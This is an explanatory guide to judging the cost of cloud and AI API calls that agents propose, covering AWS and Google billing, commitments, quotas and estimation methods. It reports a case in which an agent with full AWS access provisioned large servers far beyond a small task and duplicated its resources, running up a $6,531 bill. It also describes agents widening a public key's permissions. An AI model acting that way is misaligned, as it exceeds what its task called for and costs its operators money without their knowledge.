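# Judging what an API call will cost before an AI agent makes it

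## How usage-priced API calls are billed and what an approver sees

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs. One such request is an API call, and the values that go with it are its parameters. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out computers, storage and software through APIs, and many of the calls cost money. AI agents now make such calls too. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and making requests to outside software in a loop. This is a request from an agent that creates one small server on AWS:

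```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "aws_call",
    "arguments": {
      "service": "ec2",
      "operation": "run-instances",
      "params": {
        "ImageId": "ami-12345678",
        "InstanceType": "t3.small",
        "MinCount": 1,
        "MaxCount": 1
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Before the request runs, the agent's user may get an approval prompt, a message that lets the user allow or refuse it. It would look roughly like this:

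```text
The agent wants to use the tool aws_call

service:    ec2
operation:  run-instances
params:     ImageId ami-12345678, InstanceType t3.small,
            MinCount 1, MaxCount 1

Allow       Deny
```

Neither contains a price. The image ID identifies the software the server starts from, "t3.small" is a server type with two virtual processors and 2 GiB of memory, and the two counts set the number of servers at one. Someone who does not know AWS's price list cannot tell from this whether the server costs twenty dollars a month or two thousand.

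The request in the example is a tool call, meaning a request that an agent makes to outside software, often an API call in another form. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents find and use tools. The tool comes from YawLabs, a developer whose software passes requests on to AWS. The host is the application that runs the agent, keeps its conversation history and shows the approval prompts, and the approver is the person who has to answer them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July version of the specification, recommends that hosts ask for confirmation and that, to prevent data leaks, they show the approver a tool's inputs. Its tool definitions have no field for a price. A host can therefore follow the recommendations in full without showing a cost statement, which is whatever a prompt tells the approver about the charges a call will or may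 cause.

### The cost formula

Most cloud services have metered pricing, which means the provider measures what a customer consumes and charges the customer's account for it. A cloud account holds the customer's resources, permissions and payment details, so anyone with the right credentials can add to its bill. A usage-priced call is an API request whose cost depends on what the customer consumes during the request or after it. The server request above is also provisioning, which means creating a cloud resource such as a server or database. The provider usually charges for the resource until someone removes it.

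The basic formula is:

cost = one-off fees + hourly rate × hours running + unit price × units used

One call can incur several hourly rates and unit prices, and the cost calculation needs a separate term for each. AWS's *Amazon EC2 T3 Instances* lists a rate of $0.0209 an hour for the small server running Linux in AWS's Northern Virginia data-centre region. AWS's *Amazon VPC*, the price page for networking, adds $0.005 an hour for a public internet address. Its worked example for the Ohio region charges $0.09 per GB for traffic sent out to the internet, and the calculation below uses that rate. A general-purpose gp3 disk costs $0.08 per GiB per month, according to AWS's *Migrate Amazon EBS volumes from gp2 to gp3* (a GiB is about 1.07 GB).

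Suppose the server has a 20 GiB disk, runs for 30 days and sends out 50 GB, and other machines in the account have already used the month's free traffic.

| Item | Rate | Quantity | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | none | | $0.00 |
| Server | $0.0209 per hour | 720 hours | $15.05 |
| Public address | $0.005 per hour | 720 hours | $3.60 |
| Disk | $0.08 per GiB-month | 20 GiB | $1.60 |
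| Outgoing traffic | $0.09 per GB | 50 GB | $4.50 |
| Total before tax | | | $24.75 |

The server's own hourly rate, which is the figure an approver would probably look up, accounts for only about three fifths of the total.

### Why the request does not show its cost

AWS's *RunInstances*, the reference page for the call that creates servers, describes parameters for the network, disks, processor options and shutdown behaviour, but none for the hourly rate. AWS publishes that rate in a separate list, by server type, region and operating system, and somebody has to match the request to the right row. The call's DryRun option checks whether the caller has permission, without creating a server, but doesn't return a price.

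Prices can also change while a server is running. In August, Sayer (2026) reported in *Grand prix* that the French provider OVHcloud was raising prices by up to 87% for new and existing customers. A figure that is correct on the day of approval may be wrong for a server still running a year later.

The cost also depends on the state of the account, so two customers can send identical requests and pay different amounts. According to *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, AWS gives every customer 100 GB of free outgoing traffic a month, pooled across nearly all services and regions. If nothing else in the account had used that allowance, the traffic in the example would be free and the total would fall to $20.25. Beyond the allowance, the price per GB depends on a tier, which AWS works out from the combined traffic of fourteen services, so another team's usage can affect what this server's traffic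 costs.

Discounts matter more. A customer who has committed to a t3.small for one year pays an effective $0.012 an hour, and one who has committed for three years pays $0.008, well under half the on-demand rate. New customers may pay nothing at first, because accounts created on or after 15 July 2025 can use this server type for six months or until their credits run out, according to AWS's *Burstable performance instances*. An estimate from the public price list is therefore often too high for a particular account, but an approver cannot count on that without checking the account.

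The quantity depends on later use, and here the error can go the other way. Besides the obvious unknowns of hours and traffic, the bill depends on processor load. The t3 servers have a baseline level of processor use, 20% per processor for the t3.small, and can run above it. The request in the example leaves out CreditSpecification, the parameter that governs this, so the t3 default of "unlimited" applies. In that mode AWS charges $0.05 per processor-hour of excess use once average use over 24 hours exceeds the baseline. If a program keeps both processors fully busy, the excess is 2 × 80% = 1.6 processor-hours every hour, or $0.08, almost four times the server's own hourly rate. Over 30 days this adds $57.60 and brings the total to $82.35, with no change to the request or the prompt.

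A single call to a language model has the same problem. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text, and the caller does not know in advance how many tokens the model will produce. Nambi (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, warns in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that one five-word prompt can set off complex operations and significant costs. He adds that counting requests per second no longer helps to estimate the bill.

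Finally, one call can create additional billable resources. The example request includes neither a disk nor a public address, but the customer pays for both. The disk comes from the settings stored with the image, and a server that starts in an account's default network automatically gets a public address. AWS lists other services that create resources with public addresses in the customer's network, including its managed databases and its container service. A request can also contain less than the example does. A caller may replace the individual parameters with a launch template, which is a stored set of them, and the prompt may then show the template's name but not the server type.

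### Calls that create resources and calls that use them

Some API calls incur no further charges once they finish. AWS charges $0.10 for each analysis by Reachability Analyzer, its network-checking tool, and nothing afterward. A language model request is similar. The final number of tokens may be uncertain, but charges end when the model stops generating.

A call that creates a resource starts a charge that continues after the call returns. For example, a single request can create a NAT gateway, which lets servers on a private network reach the internet. In Ohio, AWS charges $0.045 an hour for the gateway from the time it becomes available until the customer deletes it, even if no traffic passes through it. That comes to $32.40 over 30 days, before any charges for traffic. The number of hours in the formula is open because it depends on when somebody makes a second call to remove the gateway.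 An approver can reasonably ask for a total when a call uses a resource, but a rate and a removal date are more useful when a call creates one.

A call that changes an existing resource belongs with the ones that create. Enlarging a disk adds no new item to the account, but it raises the monthly charge from then on, because AWS's *Amazon Elastic Block Store* bases that charge on the size the customer has provisioned until the customer releases the storage. It makes no difference if the disk is nearly empty. (A newer type, gp3a, works differently: AWS's *Amazon EBS General Purpose Volumes* describes it as charging for the data stored. A one-letter change in a parameter can thus alter which quantity goes into the formula.)

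The charges from one purchase can also end at different times. Charges for server time stop when the customer stops or terminates the server, but a stopped server keeps its disk, which is still billed. This can easily happen by accident, because shutting down a server from within its own operating system stops it by default rather than terminating it. The hourly charge for traffic mirroring, an AWS feature that copies a server's network traffic for inspection, continues even after the server is gone unless someone deletes the mirroring session.

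### What changes when an agent makes the calls

None of these billing rules is specific to AI. The same prices and defaults apply when a person sets up a server by hand. But that person has normally picked the server type and knows roughly what it is for, whereas the approver of an agent's call didn't pick it and doesn't know its purpose.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* recounts a case from May 2026 in which an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network made up mostly of very small servers. The agent decided that the job needed five machines with 48 processors each, plus load balancers and other services. People who knew the network estimated that a server for $5 a month would have been enough. The operator found out about a day later, from a card charge of $6,531.30. No one had to approve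 the agent's actions, so the case is not evidence that approval fails. An approval prompt would have shown the server type, m8g.12xlarge, but an approver would also have needed to know what such a machine costs and that the task did not require one.

The agent made the bill larger by applying its template, a file that describes a whole group of resources, several times, with each run duplicating the group. A single approval can also cover many calls. AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* describes a tool that runs Python scripts with access to AWS, for work such as parallel calls and retries. According to YawLabs, which offers a rival product, AWS had removed the tool that made single calls by September 2026, so even a simple look-up now reaches the host as a script. The approver then has to read code, where one number in a loop may determine whether the script creates one server or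 fifty.

The tool's name doesn't help the approver much either. AWS (2026) announced in May that agents could reach any of its APIs through a single tool, and it counts more than 15,000 operations. An approver can therefore see the same tool name for a free request to list servers and for a request to create a hundred of them. If the host lets the user approve a tool permanently, that approval covers both requests. AWS (2025) said at the preview that the tool server itself is free, and that customers pay for the resources they create with it and for data transfer.

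Some calls run without an approval prompt. MCP only recommends confirmation, and users of AWS Labs' *AWS API MCP Server*, an older tool server from AWS, have to turn on an option to be asked for consent before a call that changes something. According to a post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and isolate the agent instead. Isolating the agent from the user's own files does little to limit cost if it still holds credentials for a cloud account.

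An agent in a loop can also make hundreds of calls in the time a person creating servers by hand makes a few, and the person has time to notice a mistake between calls. InfoQ reports that AWS's cost data can run up to 24 hours behind actual use, a delay known as billing lag. An approver who allows a costly call at nine in the morning may see nothing unusual on the billing page that afternoon, even if the agent has repeated the call every minute since.

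## Recognising a call that starts a charge

AWS's cost data can be a day old, so an approver has to recognise a billable call from the request. The call's name helps only sometimes. Most people would guess that `run-instances` costs money, but few would guess that `create-organization` can end an AWS customer's free plan. Sorting calls by how the charge arises works better, because the approver then also knows roughly when the charge will stop.

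| How the charge arises | Example | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| A resource bills until someone removes it | Creating a NAT gateway | When someone deletes the gateway and releases its address |
| A service or higher tier becomes payable | Enabling the Gemini API on a Google project | When someone switches it off, if the provider allows that |
| The customer commits to a term | Subscribing to AWS Shield Advanced | At the end of the term, if renewal is off |
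| The provider bills for each request | Sending a prompt to a language model | When the request finishes |
| The call uses up something limited | Exhausting a monthly quota | When the quota resets or someone raises it |

One call can fall into several rows. For example, registering a domain commits the customer to at least a year's fee and also creates a resource with its own monthly charge.

### Resources that bill until someone removes them

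Servers are the typical case. Verbs such as create, run, allocate, start and deploy are a reasonable first clue. A better one is whether something will exist after the call that was not there before. This command creates a NAT gateway:

```text
aws ec2 create-nat-gateway \
  --subnet-id subnet-12345678 \
  --allocation-id eipalloc-12345678
```

The two IDs identify a part of the customer's network and a reserved public address. The command does not show the hourly rates, which in Ohio total $36 over 30 days for the gateway and the address. Deleting the gateway does not release the address, so an agent that makes only that call leaves the customer paying $3.60 every 30 days for an unused address.

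Companion resources are harder to spot when the request goes to a different system. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software in containers, orders a load balancer from the cloud provider when a configuration file contains the line `type: LoadBalancer`. A load balancer spreads incoming traffic over several servers. The approver sees only a change to Kubernetes, not a request to AWS or Google. If someone later deletes the Kubernetes cluster without first deleting that entry, the load balancer can remain and continue to incur charges.

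A disk can also remain after a customer terminates its server. By default, AWS keeps any extra disk that the customer attached while the server was running. Rackspace's *AWS Free Tier Explained* lists forgotten servers, disks, addresses and load balancers among the causes of unplanned AWS charges.

An AI service charges once for a prompt to a shared model, but it can keep charging for a model deployed to a customer's own endpoint, because the machines may keep running even when nobody sends a prompt. In *Unexpected Vertex AI charges (£900+)* (2026), a thread on a Google forum, a new customer describes a bill of about £925 for March, including about £440 for Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. The customer had not realised that endpoints could cost money when not in active use. Nobody in the thread established that an idle endpoint was the cause. Usage spiked from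 28 to 30 March, so a job that ran for a few days could also have caused the charges.

Even a request that looks like an ordinary model call can start a charge that continues after the call ends. A developer who sends the same long document to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, many times can store it in a cache and pay less for each later request. But Google also charges for the time the cached tokens are stored, according to its *Billing*. ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini*, a page that tracks AI prices, recorded a storage price of $1.00 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.5 Flash in August 2026. At that rate, storing half a million tokens for a day costs $12, while reading them once from the cache costs 7.5 cents.

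### Switching on a service or a higher tier

Some calls cost nothing themselves but make later requests billable. This command enables the Gemini API on a Google Cloud project, the unit in which Google groups resources, permissions and billing:

```text
gcloud services enable generativelanguage.googleapis.com
```

The command that enables the Gemini API contains the name of the service but no quantity or price. Google charges later, when someone sends Gemini a prompt. Until June 2026, though, running the command could change who was able to send prompts.

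An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and Google used it to identify which project to bill. For more than a decade, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets, according to Leon of Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials (*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*). Google's instructions for Maps had developers paste the key into the code of a web page, where any visitor could read it. Then the Gemini API began to accept the same keys. Once somebody enabled Gemini on a project, anyone with an unrestricted key from that project could send prompts at the project's expense, even if the key had been on a public web page for years. New keys were unrestricted by default, and Google gave no warning when a developer enabled Gemini on a project with public keys.

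The two steps could be years apart and involve different people. One developer puts a Maps key on the company's website, and three years later a colleague enables Gemini for an internal prototype. Someone approving the colleague's request would have no reason to think about the website.

To measure the problem, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 TiB of web pages. It found 2,863 keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers used that key to retrieve a list of models from the Gemini API.

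The count covers only keys that appeared in one archive of web pages, so the real number was probably higher. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 mobile apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys. That figure is for Google keys in general, so it cannot simply be added to the 2,863.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers had sent examples from Google's own websites, and by 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. The general fix took longer, and by the time it came, attackers had already used stolen keys to run up large bills. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026)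 and Google's own notices give the main steps:

- On 7 May 2026, Google blocked unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time.
- On 19 June, Google stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini.
- Developers who create a key in Google's cloud console now have to restrict it to at least one API.
- Google AI Studio, the company's website for Gemini developers, now issues "auth keys", which belong to a specific software identity and by default work only with Gemini.

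Google also planned to reject all older "standard" keys, including restricted ones, from September 2026, but it is unclear whether it has done so. Google's documentation still describes the deadline as upcoming, and Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide last updated on 29 November, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys.

Enabling Gemini no longer lets an unrestricted Maps key run paid prompts, but a call that edits a key's restrictions still might. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans for apps built with AI, describes how an agent adding an AI feature may reuse the app's existing public key and add Gemini to the services the key can reach. If Google still accepts restricted standard keys, that edit is enough to let the public key run paid prompts.

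Spending limits can also rise without any call. Johnson (2026), in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, reported that Google could raise a customer's Gemini limit from $250 to $100,000 without the customer's involvement. Google's own pages largely confirm this. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced in March that Google would move customers to higher tiers automatically and that each tier's cap would apply to the whole billing account. Google gives these conditions:

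| Tier | Condition | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | An active billing account | $250 |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

There is a step at $2,000, and the top cap is not $100,000 for everyone, but Google does not ask for consent at either step. Spending on any Google Cloud product counts towards the conditions, so a company that has paid for Maps for years may qualify for the highest tier before it sends Gemini a prompt. Johnson reports that Google intends to keep the policy. A cap that the customer sets on a project is separate and stays the same, so an approver relying on a $250 limit should check whether it is the customer's cap or Google's.

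On AWS, the comparable step is the move from the free plan to the paid one. An account on the free plan incurs no charges, and AWS closes it after six months or when its credits run out. On the paid plan, the customer pays for any usage that the credits do not cover. The direct way to switch is AWS's *UpgradeAccountPlan*, a call whose only field takes the value FREE or PAID. Several other actions switch the plan as a side effect. AWS gives the list in its billing guide:

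- joining AWS Organizations, which puts several accounts under one bill
- setting up a landing zone in Control Tower, a ready-made arrangement of several accounts
- joining the AWS Partner Network
- creating a Professional Services contract
- enrolling in an Enterprise Agreement
- buying a Skill Builder Team subscription, which is for training
- designating the account as compliant with HIPAA or SEC rules, which cover US health data and securities

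According to an earlier version of the AWS FAQ, creating an organisation makes Free Tier credits expire, just as joining one does. An agent could easily do either, because keeping test and production systems in separate accounts is standard advice. In the forum thread *AWS Free Tier credits expiration after joining AWS Organization*, a customer who had followed that advice complains that AWS sends no email when credits expire for this reason.

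AWS changed its sign-up process in October 2026, and its current FAQ no longer contains the list. An AWS support article still lists organisations and Control Tower, so it is safer to assume that at least these two trigger the upgrade. According to the FAQ, customers cannot switch back from the paid plan to the free one.

A charge can also start when a trial ends. Customers on the paid plan can try some AWS services free for a short period, and Rackspace warns that standard prices then apply automatically unless they stop using the service.

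### Commitments and renewals

This command commits the customer to at least $36,000:

```text
aws shield create-subscription
```

The CreateSubscription call subscribes an AWS account to Shield Advanced, a service that protects websites against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic. AWS's *CreateSubscription* page lists no request parameters, and a successful call returns an empty response, so neither the approver nor the agent sees a price at any point. AWS's price page gives a fee of $3,000 a month with a one-year commitment, plus a charge for outgoing data. In one of its examples, a customer who sends 1,000 GB a month through a load balancer pays another $50, on top of the normal load balancer charges.

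Automatic renewal is on from the start. It is controlled through a different call, and according to AWS's *UpdateSubscription* the customer can change it only in the last 30 days of the subscription. An approver therefore can't ask the agent to subscribe without renewal, and can at most set a reminder that day to change the setting eleven months later.

The cost also depends on whether another account in the organisation already subscribes. AWS normally charges the $3,000 monthly fee only once per payer account, the one that pays for all the others, so the same command does not add a second fee if another account already subscribes. AWS bills the fee to the payer account, so it may not appear on the bill of the account where the agent works. The agent may not need the service, since every AWS customer already has Shield Standard, the basic version, for free.

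Domain registration costs far less but is easier to approve without thinking. A request to AWS's *RegisterDomain* must include a domain name and contact details, and it also sets a term of one to ten years. The optional AutoRenew parameter defaults to true, so if the agent leaves it out, AWS will renew the domain at the end of the term, even if the agent needed it only for a two-week test. The request contains no price, so the approver has to look it up separately. According to AWS's *register_domain*, the price depends on the ending of the name, such as .com. AWS also charges monthly for a hosted zone, the set of records that direct traffic for the domain. According to the documentation for Alchemy, a tool for managing cloud resources from code, AWS creates this zone automatically during registration.

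A third kind of commitment is reserved capacity:

```text
aws ec2 purchase-reserved-instances-offering \
  --reserved-instances-offering-id a1b2c3d4-5678-90ab-cdef-EXAMPLE11111 \
  --instance-count 20
```

A Reserved Instance gives the customer a lower hourly rate on a type of server in return for a one- or three-year commitment. The offering ID is an arbitrary string, so the approver cannot tell from it which server type, term or price the agent has chosen. The agent can look these up with a separate call, `DescribeReservedInstancesOfferings`, and an approver should ask to see the result. Suppose the ID is for a one-year reservation of a t3.small at an effective $0.012 an hour. Each reservation then costs $105.12, and the twenty together cost $2,102.40.

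According to AWS's *PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering*, a Reserved Instance purchase happens immediately unless the request gives a later time. The customer cannot cancel a completed purchase, according to AWS's *Buy Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2*, but can cancel a queued one before its scheduled date.

The purchase does not start any servers, and it can reduce the bill. Compared with the on-demand rate of $0.0209 an hour, a reservation saves money if a matching server runs for more than about 57% of the year. An agent told to cut costs might well propose one. Whether that is a good idea depends on how long the company will need the servers, which the agent may not know.

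### Charges for each request

Changing a single parameter can more than double the cost of a call to a language model. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, and Gemini 4 Argon at $4 and $20. One answer can run to a million tokens, so the output of a single request could cost $7.50 or $20 depending on the model name. Sending the request to a particular region instead of Google's global service adds 10%. A promotion halved the price of Argon until 30 November 2026, so an identical request cost twice as much the next day.

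Google Cloud normally charges only for requests that succeed, but since 13 November it has made an exception for Gemini 4. If an answer exceeds 32,000 tokens and the request then times out, the customer still pays for the tokens it can retrieve. An agent that retries after each timeout could pay several times for one answer.

The charge on a customer's card can be much larger than the cost of the request that triggered it. Many Gemini customers pay in advance and can have Google top up their balance automatically. In Google's example, a balance below $30 triggers a $100 payment, so a prompt that costs a few cents can result in a $100 charge. The money remains available for later prompts, but the credits are generally non-refundable and expire after a year.

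A database may charge for the amount of data a request reads, even if the request returns very little. The Scan call in DynamoDB, an AWS database, reads through a table and applies any filter only after reading the records. An agent that scans a table of three million records to find three pays for reading all three million.

Providers usually bill text messages by the part. A part holds 160 characters of plain text, but only 70 if the message contains an emoji. If a message needs several parts, each holds a few characters fewer because it also carries the data that joins them together. A plain-text message of 150 characters is therefore one part, but adding an emoji makes it three. The price per part also varies with the recipient's country.

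Google's Places API, which returns information on places such as shops and restaurants, charges according to the fields the caller requests. Google bills the whole request at the rate of its most expensive field, so a request for a restaurant's address costs more if the agent also asks for reviews it does not need.

Some calls that only read data still cost money, including database scans, map look-ups and calls to AWS's Reachability Analyzer. AWS even bills for each request to its Cost Explorer API, which an agent could use to check its spending. MCP lets a developer mark a tool as read-only, but that label describes whether the tool changes data, not whether calling it is free.

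Next year, reading a file in Google Drive will also start a charge for some customers. Google has two tiers for programs that use Drive. Projects on the Standard Tier never pay, but they can make at most 5,000 requests a day through Google's finished MCP servers. On the Scaled Tier, which has higher limits, charges begin on 1 April 2027. A program that uses the Drive API directly will then pay only above a free daily allowance, while one that uses the Drive MCP server will pay from the first request. Whether reading a file is free could therefore depend on which tool the agent picks. Google's *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (2026) predicts that under 1% of developers will need more than the standard limits.

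### Costs other than money

A free call can still stop other work. Google does not charge for the tokens of a Gemini request that fails with an error, but the request counts against the customer's quota, which limits requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day. An agent that keeps repeating a faulty request can therefore leave too little quota for a product that shares it.

When a billing account reaches the monthly cap for its tier, Google pauses the Gemini API for every project on that account until the first of the next month, so an experiment in one project can take down a live product in another. *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a post on a Google forum, describes a company that reached its $250 cap through normal use. Its production system could make no more Gemini calls until the next billing cycle. The account was still on Tier 1, although it had spent nearly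 $2,000 in total and Tier 2 requires only $100, which shows that an automatic upgrade may not arrive in time. Customers who pay in advance face a similar risk, because all their keys stop working when the shared balance reaches zero.

A single NAT gateway would use up the initial $100 of credit on AWS's free plan in about three months, even without counting the charge for its IP address. When the credit runs out, AWS suspends the account, and the customer has 90 days to move to the paid plan before AWS deletes the data.

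Network addresses can run out too. An AWS subnet with 256 private addresses has room for only 251 devices, because AWS reserves five. If an agent starts 200 small servers there for a test, a colleague may be unable to add servers to a product that uses the same subnet, and the price of the test servers doesn't reflect that risk.

### Questions for an unfamiliar call

These questions place most calls that an approver has not seen before:

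1. Will anything exist after the call that did not exist before, or will something become larger? If so, what does it cost per hour or month, and what else has to go when someone removes it?
2. Does the call enable a service, change a plan, link accounts or edit what a key can do? If so, who will be able to spend money afterwards who could not before?
3. Does it buy, register, reserve or subscribe to anything? If so, for how long, and does it renew by default?
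4. Does the provider bill by the request, message, token or amount of data read? If so, how often might the agent repeat the call?
5. Does it use a quota, credit balance or range of addresses that other work needs?

Before it asks for approval, the agent should look up the default for AutoRenew in the API reference and the price of Shield Advanced on a price page, because the request alone often doesn't contain such information.

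The list misses charges that no call starts, such as those that follow an automatic tier upgrade or the end of a trial. It can also miss changes to settings that lead to charges only later. Raising the maximum size of a server group that grows with traffic adds no servers that day, but the group may become ten times larger during a busy week. After a call turns on more detailed logging, every request writes extra data that the provider may bill for.

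Tools that hide other calls are the largest gap. A company might give its agent a tool named `send_report` that queries a database, has a language model write a summary and texts it to 500 people. All three steps cost money, but the approver sees only the tool's name and perhaps the report's date. Only someone who knows how the tool works can answer the questions about it, so its developer needs to put the answers in its description.

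## Estimating what a proposed call will cost

Once an approver knows that a call will start a charge, they need to estimate its size. The estimate requires the provider's rates, a list of everything the call creates, and a guess about how long and how heavily people will use those resources. Anyone with the right documentation can check the rates and the list. The guess usually causes most of the error, so the estimate should show it separately.

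### The procedure

1. Look up the rate for the exact region, size, software version and payment plan in the request.
2. List everything the call will create or switch on, including what it creates by default, and find a rate for each item.
3. Choose a duration and a usage level, and write both next to the result.
4. Work out three figures: the expected cost, the cost per month if left running, and the highest cost the account's limits allow.

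The expected cost covers the task as planned, for example a two-week test. The monthly cost matters if nobody deletes the resources afterwards. The highest cost is what the call could cost if the usage guess is wrong. An approver would probably want to treat two calls with an expected cost of $80 differently if one cannot exceed $90 and the other could reach thousands.

Each rate applies to one combination of settings, and changing a setting that looks unimportant can change the rate a lot. Bytebase's *db.t4g.large pricing*, a third-party price list, lists a small PostgreSQL database server at $94 a month in Northern Virginia and $162 in Hong Kong.

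The software version can affect the cost even more. AWS charges extra for running versions of PostgreSQL that the open-source community no longer supports. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL pricing*, a customer in Ohio who runs version 12 pays an extra $0.10 per virtual processor per hour until the end of February 2027, and $0.20 after that. For a server with two virtual processors, the surcharge is $146 a month now and $292 from March 2027. An agent can incur this surcharge by restoring an old backup to a new database, and the approver may see only the name of the backup.

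The current rate can also be hard to find. AWS's page for PostgreSQL databases shows the hourly rates in a selector, so an agent that fetches the page as text may not get them. Third-party lists are easier to read but can be out of date; Bytebase's figures are from July. Old announcements can also be misleading. In February 2024, AWS (2024) added 750 free hours of public address use a month to its 12-month free tier. Newer accounts have different rules, so an agent that deducted those hours would get their bills wrong.

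The list of items should include copies. RDS, AWS's managed database service, has a Multi-AZ option that either keeps a standby copy of the database in a second data-centre zone or runs three database servers in three zones. Extras are also charged for each copy. A dedicated log volume, which is a separate disk for the database's transaction log, costs $428 a month in Northern Virginia and $856 with one standby. A single setting can cost more than four times as much as the small database server it applies to.

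The hourly charge for a NAT gateway can also multiply, because a regional gateway can cover several zones and AWS charges $0.045 an hour for each. In an AWS example, the charge is $0.135 an hour, which corresponds to three zones, or $98.55 a month. AWS also charges $0.045 for each GB that passes through the gateway, on top of the normal price of traffic to the internet.

The agent often knows the intended duration from the task, and the approver can ask for it. If nobody knows, a month is a sensible default. Many calculators count a month as 730 hours, a twelfth of a year, so their totals are slightly higher than those for 30 days. Measurements from a similar running system are the best basis for estimating usage. Without them, it is better to calculate low, expected and high estimates than a single one.

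### Sources of an estimate

Several kinds of tool can supply part of an estimate, but each leaves something out.

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's price-list API | The public rate for one item | Other items the call creates, usage, the account's discounts |
| Provider's calculator | A monthly total for the items entered | Anything the user does not enter |
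| Template estimator | A total for the resources in a template | Usage that nobody has specified, resources outside the template |
| Pricing tool over MCP | Prices that the agent can look up during a task | Anything the agent does not ask about |
| Token counter | The size of a prompt | The answer and any later requests |
| BigQuery dry run | The amount of data a query will read | Storage for the results, some special functions |

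A price-list API is the most direct source for a program, but the program has to pick the right row. For common calls, a host could choose the row using the server type and region in the request. It would still need rules for the disk and the public address, since the request may mention neither.

Pricing calculators simplify the arithmetic but don't improve the assumptions behind it. Google Cloud's *Cost Estimate Summary* (2025), produced by Google's calculator, gives $99.84 a month for a server with four virtual processors, made up of $97.84 for 730 hours of server time and $2.00 for a 20 GiB disk. It has no line for network traffic, and Google states that such estimates are not binding.

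Template estimators such as Infracost read a file that describes a group of resources and estimate the group's price before anyone creates it. AWS's own template service, CloudFormation, also offers cost estimates. These estimates work well for servers and disks, whose sizes are in the file, but someone usually has to supply the traffic and request counts. An agent that makes individual API calls has no template to check, which is one reason to have it write one first. The estimate also covers only one copy of the resources. In the DN42 case, an agent applied its template several times, so even a correct estimate for the template would have been too low.

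An MCP pricing tool saves the approver a search, but the agent decides what to look up. If it asks for the price of a server but not its disk, the estimate will be incomplete even though the price returned is correct. The agent may also copy a figure wrongly or use the wrong region. Having the host calculate the price from the parameters of the proposed call is safer, because the figure then doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

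### Example: a server with a database

Suppose an agent proposes creating a small web application for a two-week test, with a t4g.large web server and a PostgreSQL database on a db.t4g.large server, both in Northern Virginia. The table shows the charges that hardly depend on use. The web server's price comes from Holori's *AWS t4g.large Price*, another third-party list, and the database server's price comes from Bytebase. Both prices date from July 2026, so an approver should check them against AWS's calculator before relying on them.

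| Item | Rate | Quantity | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | $0.0672 per hour | 730 hours | $49.06 |
| Database server | $94 per month | 1 month | $94.00 |
| Public address | $0.005 per hour | 730 hours | $3.65 |
| Web server's disk | $0.08 per GiB-month | 20 GiB | $1.60 |
| Database storage | $0.125 per GiB-month | 20 GiB | $2.50 |
| Total before traffic and tax | | | $150.81 |

The storage rate is AWS's rate for io1, a faster disk than this database needs. General-purpose storage is cheaper, so $2.50 is a safe upper figure. When an exact rate is missing, using the price of a more expensive option is better than leaving the item out. The total excludes extra backups, which AWS charges for separately.

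Traffic and processor use are harder to predict. The next table assumes that nothing else in the account uses AWS's 100 GB of free outgoing traffic, and that traffic beyond that costs $0.09 per GB.

| | Quiet | Expected | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 100 GB | 500 GB | 5,000 GB |
| Charges from the first table | $150.81 | $150.81 | $150.81 |
| Traffic charge | $0.00 | $36.00 | $441.00 |
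| Extra processor use | $0.00 | $0.00 | $117.53 |
| Total per month | $150.81 | $186.81 | $709.34 |

The processor charge in the busy case is calculated for both machines running at full load all month. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 T4g Instances*, a t4g.large has two virtual processors, each with a baseline of 30%. At full load, the excess is 2 × 70% = 1.4 processor-hours every hour. AWS charges $0.04 per excess processor-hour for the web server and $0.075 for the database. If the database server has the same baseline, the extra charges are $40.88 a month for the web server and $76.65 for the database.

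A 10% error in the web server's rate would change the total by about $5, while sending 5,000 GB instead of 500 GB would change it by $405. Someone who wants a better estimate should therefore focus on estimating traffic, perhaps by measuring the application's traffic for a day.

The agent can also remove some of the uncertainty by setting the web server's CreditSpecification parameter to "standard" before it makes the call. AWS then slows the server down when it has used up its allowance instead of charging for the excess. RDS runs T4g databases in unlimited mode, so the database could still incur the extra $76.65.

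The highest possible cost depends on what limits the charges. The request sets no limit on traffic. If the account has no limit either, the web server's bandwidth gives a rough ceiling. Holori lists that bandwidth as up to 0.51 gigabits per second. A server sending data at that speed for 730 hours would transfer about 168,000 GB, which costs about $15,000 at $0.09 per GB. AWS's lower rates for large volumes would reduce this figure, and short bursts above 0.51 gigabits per second could increase it.

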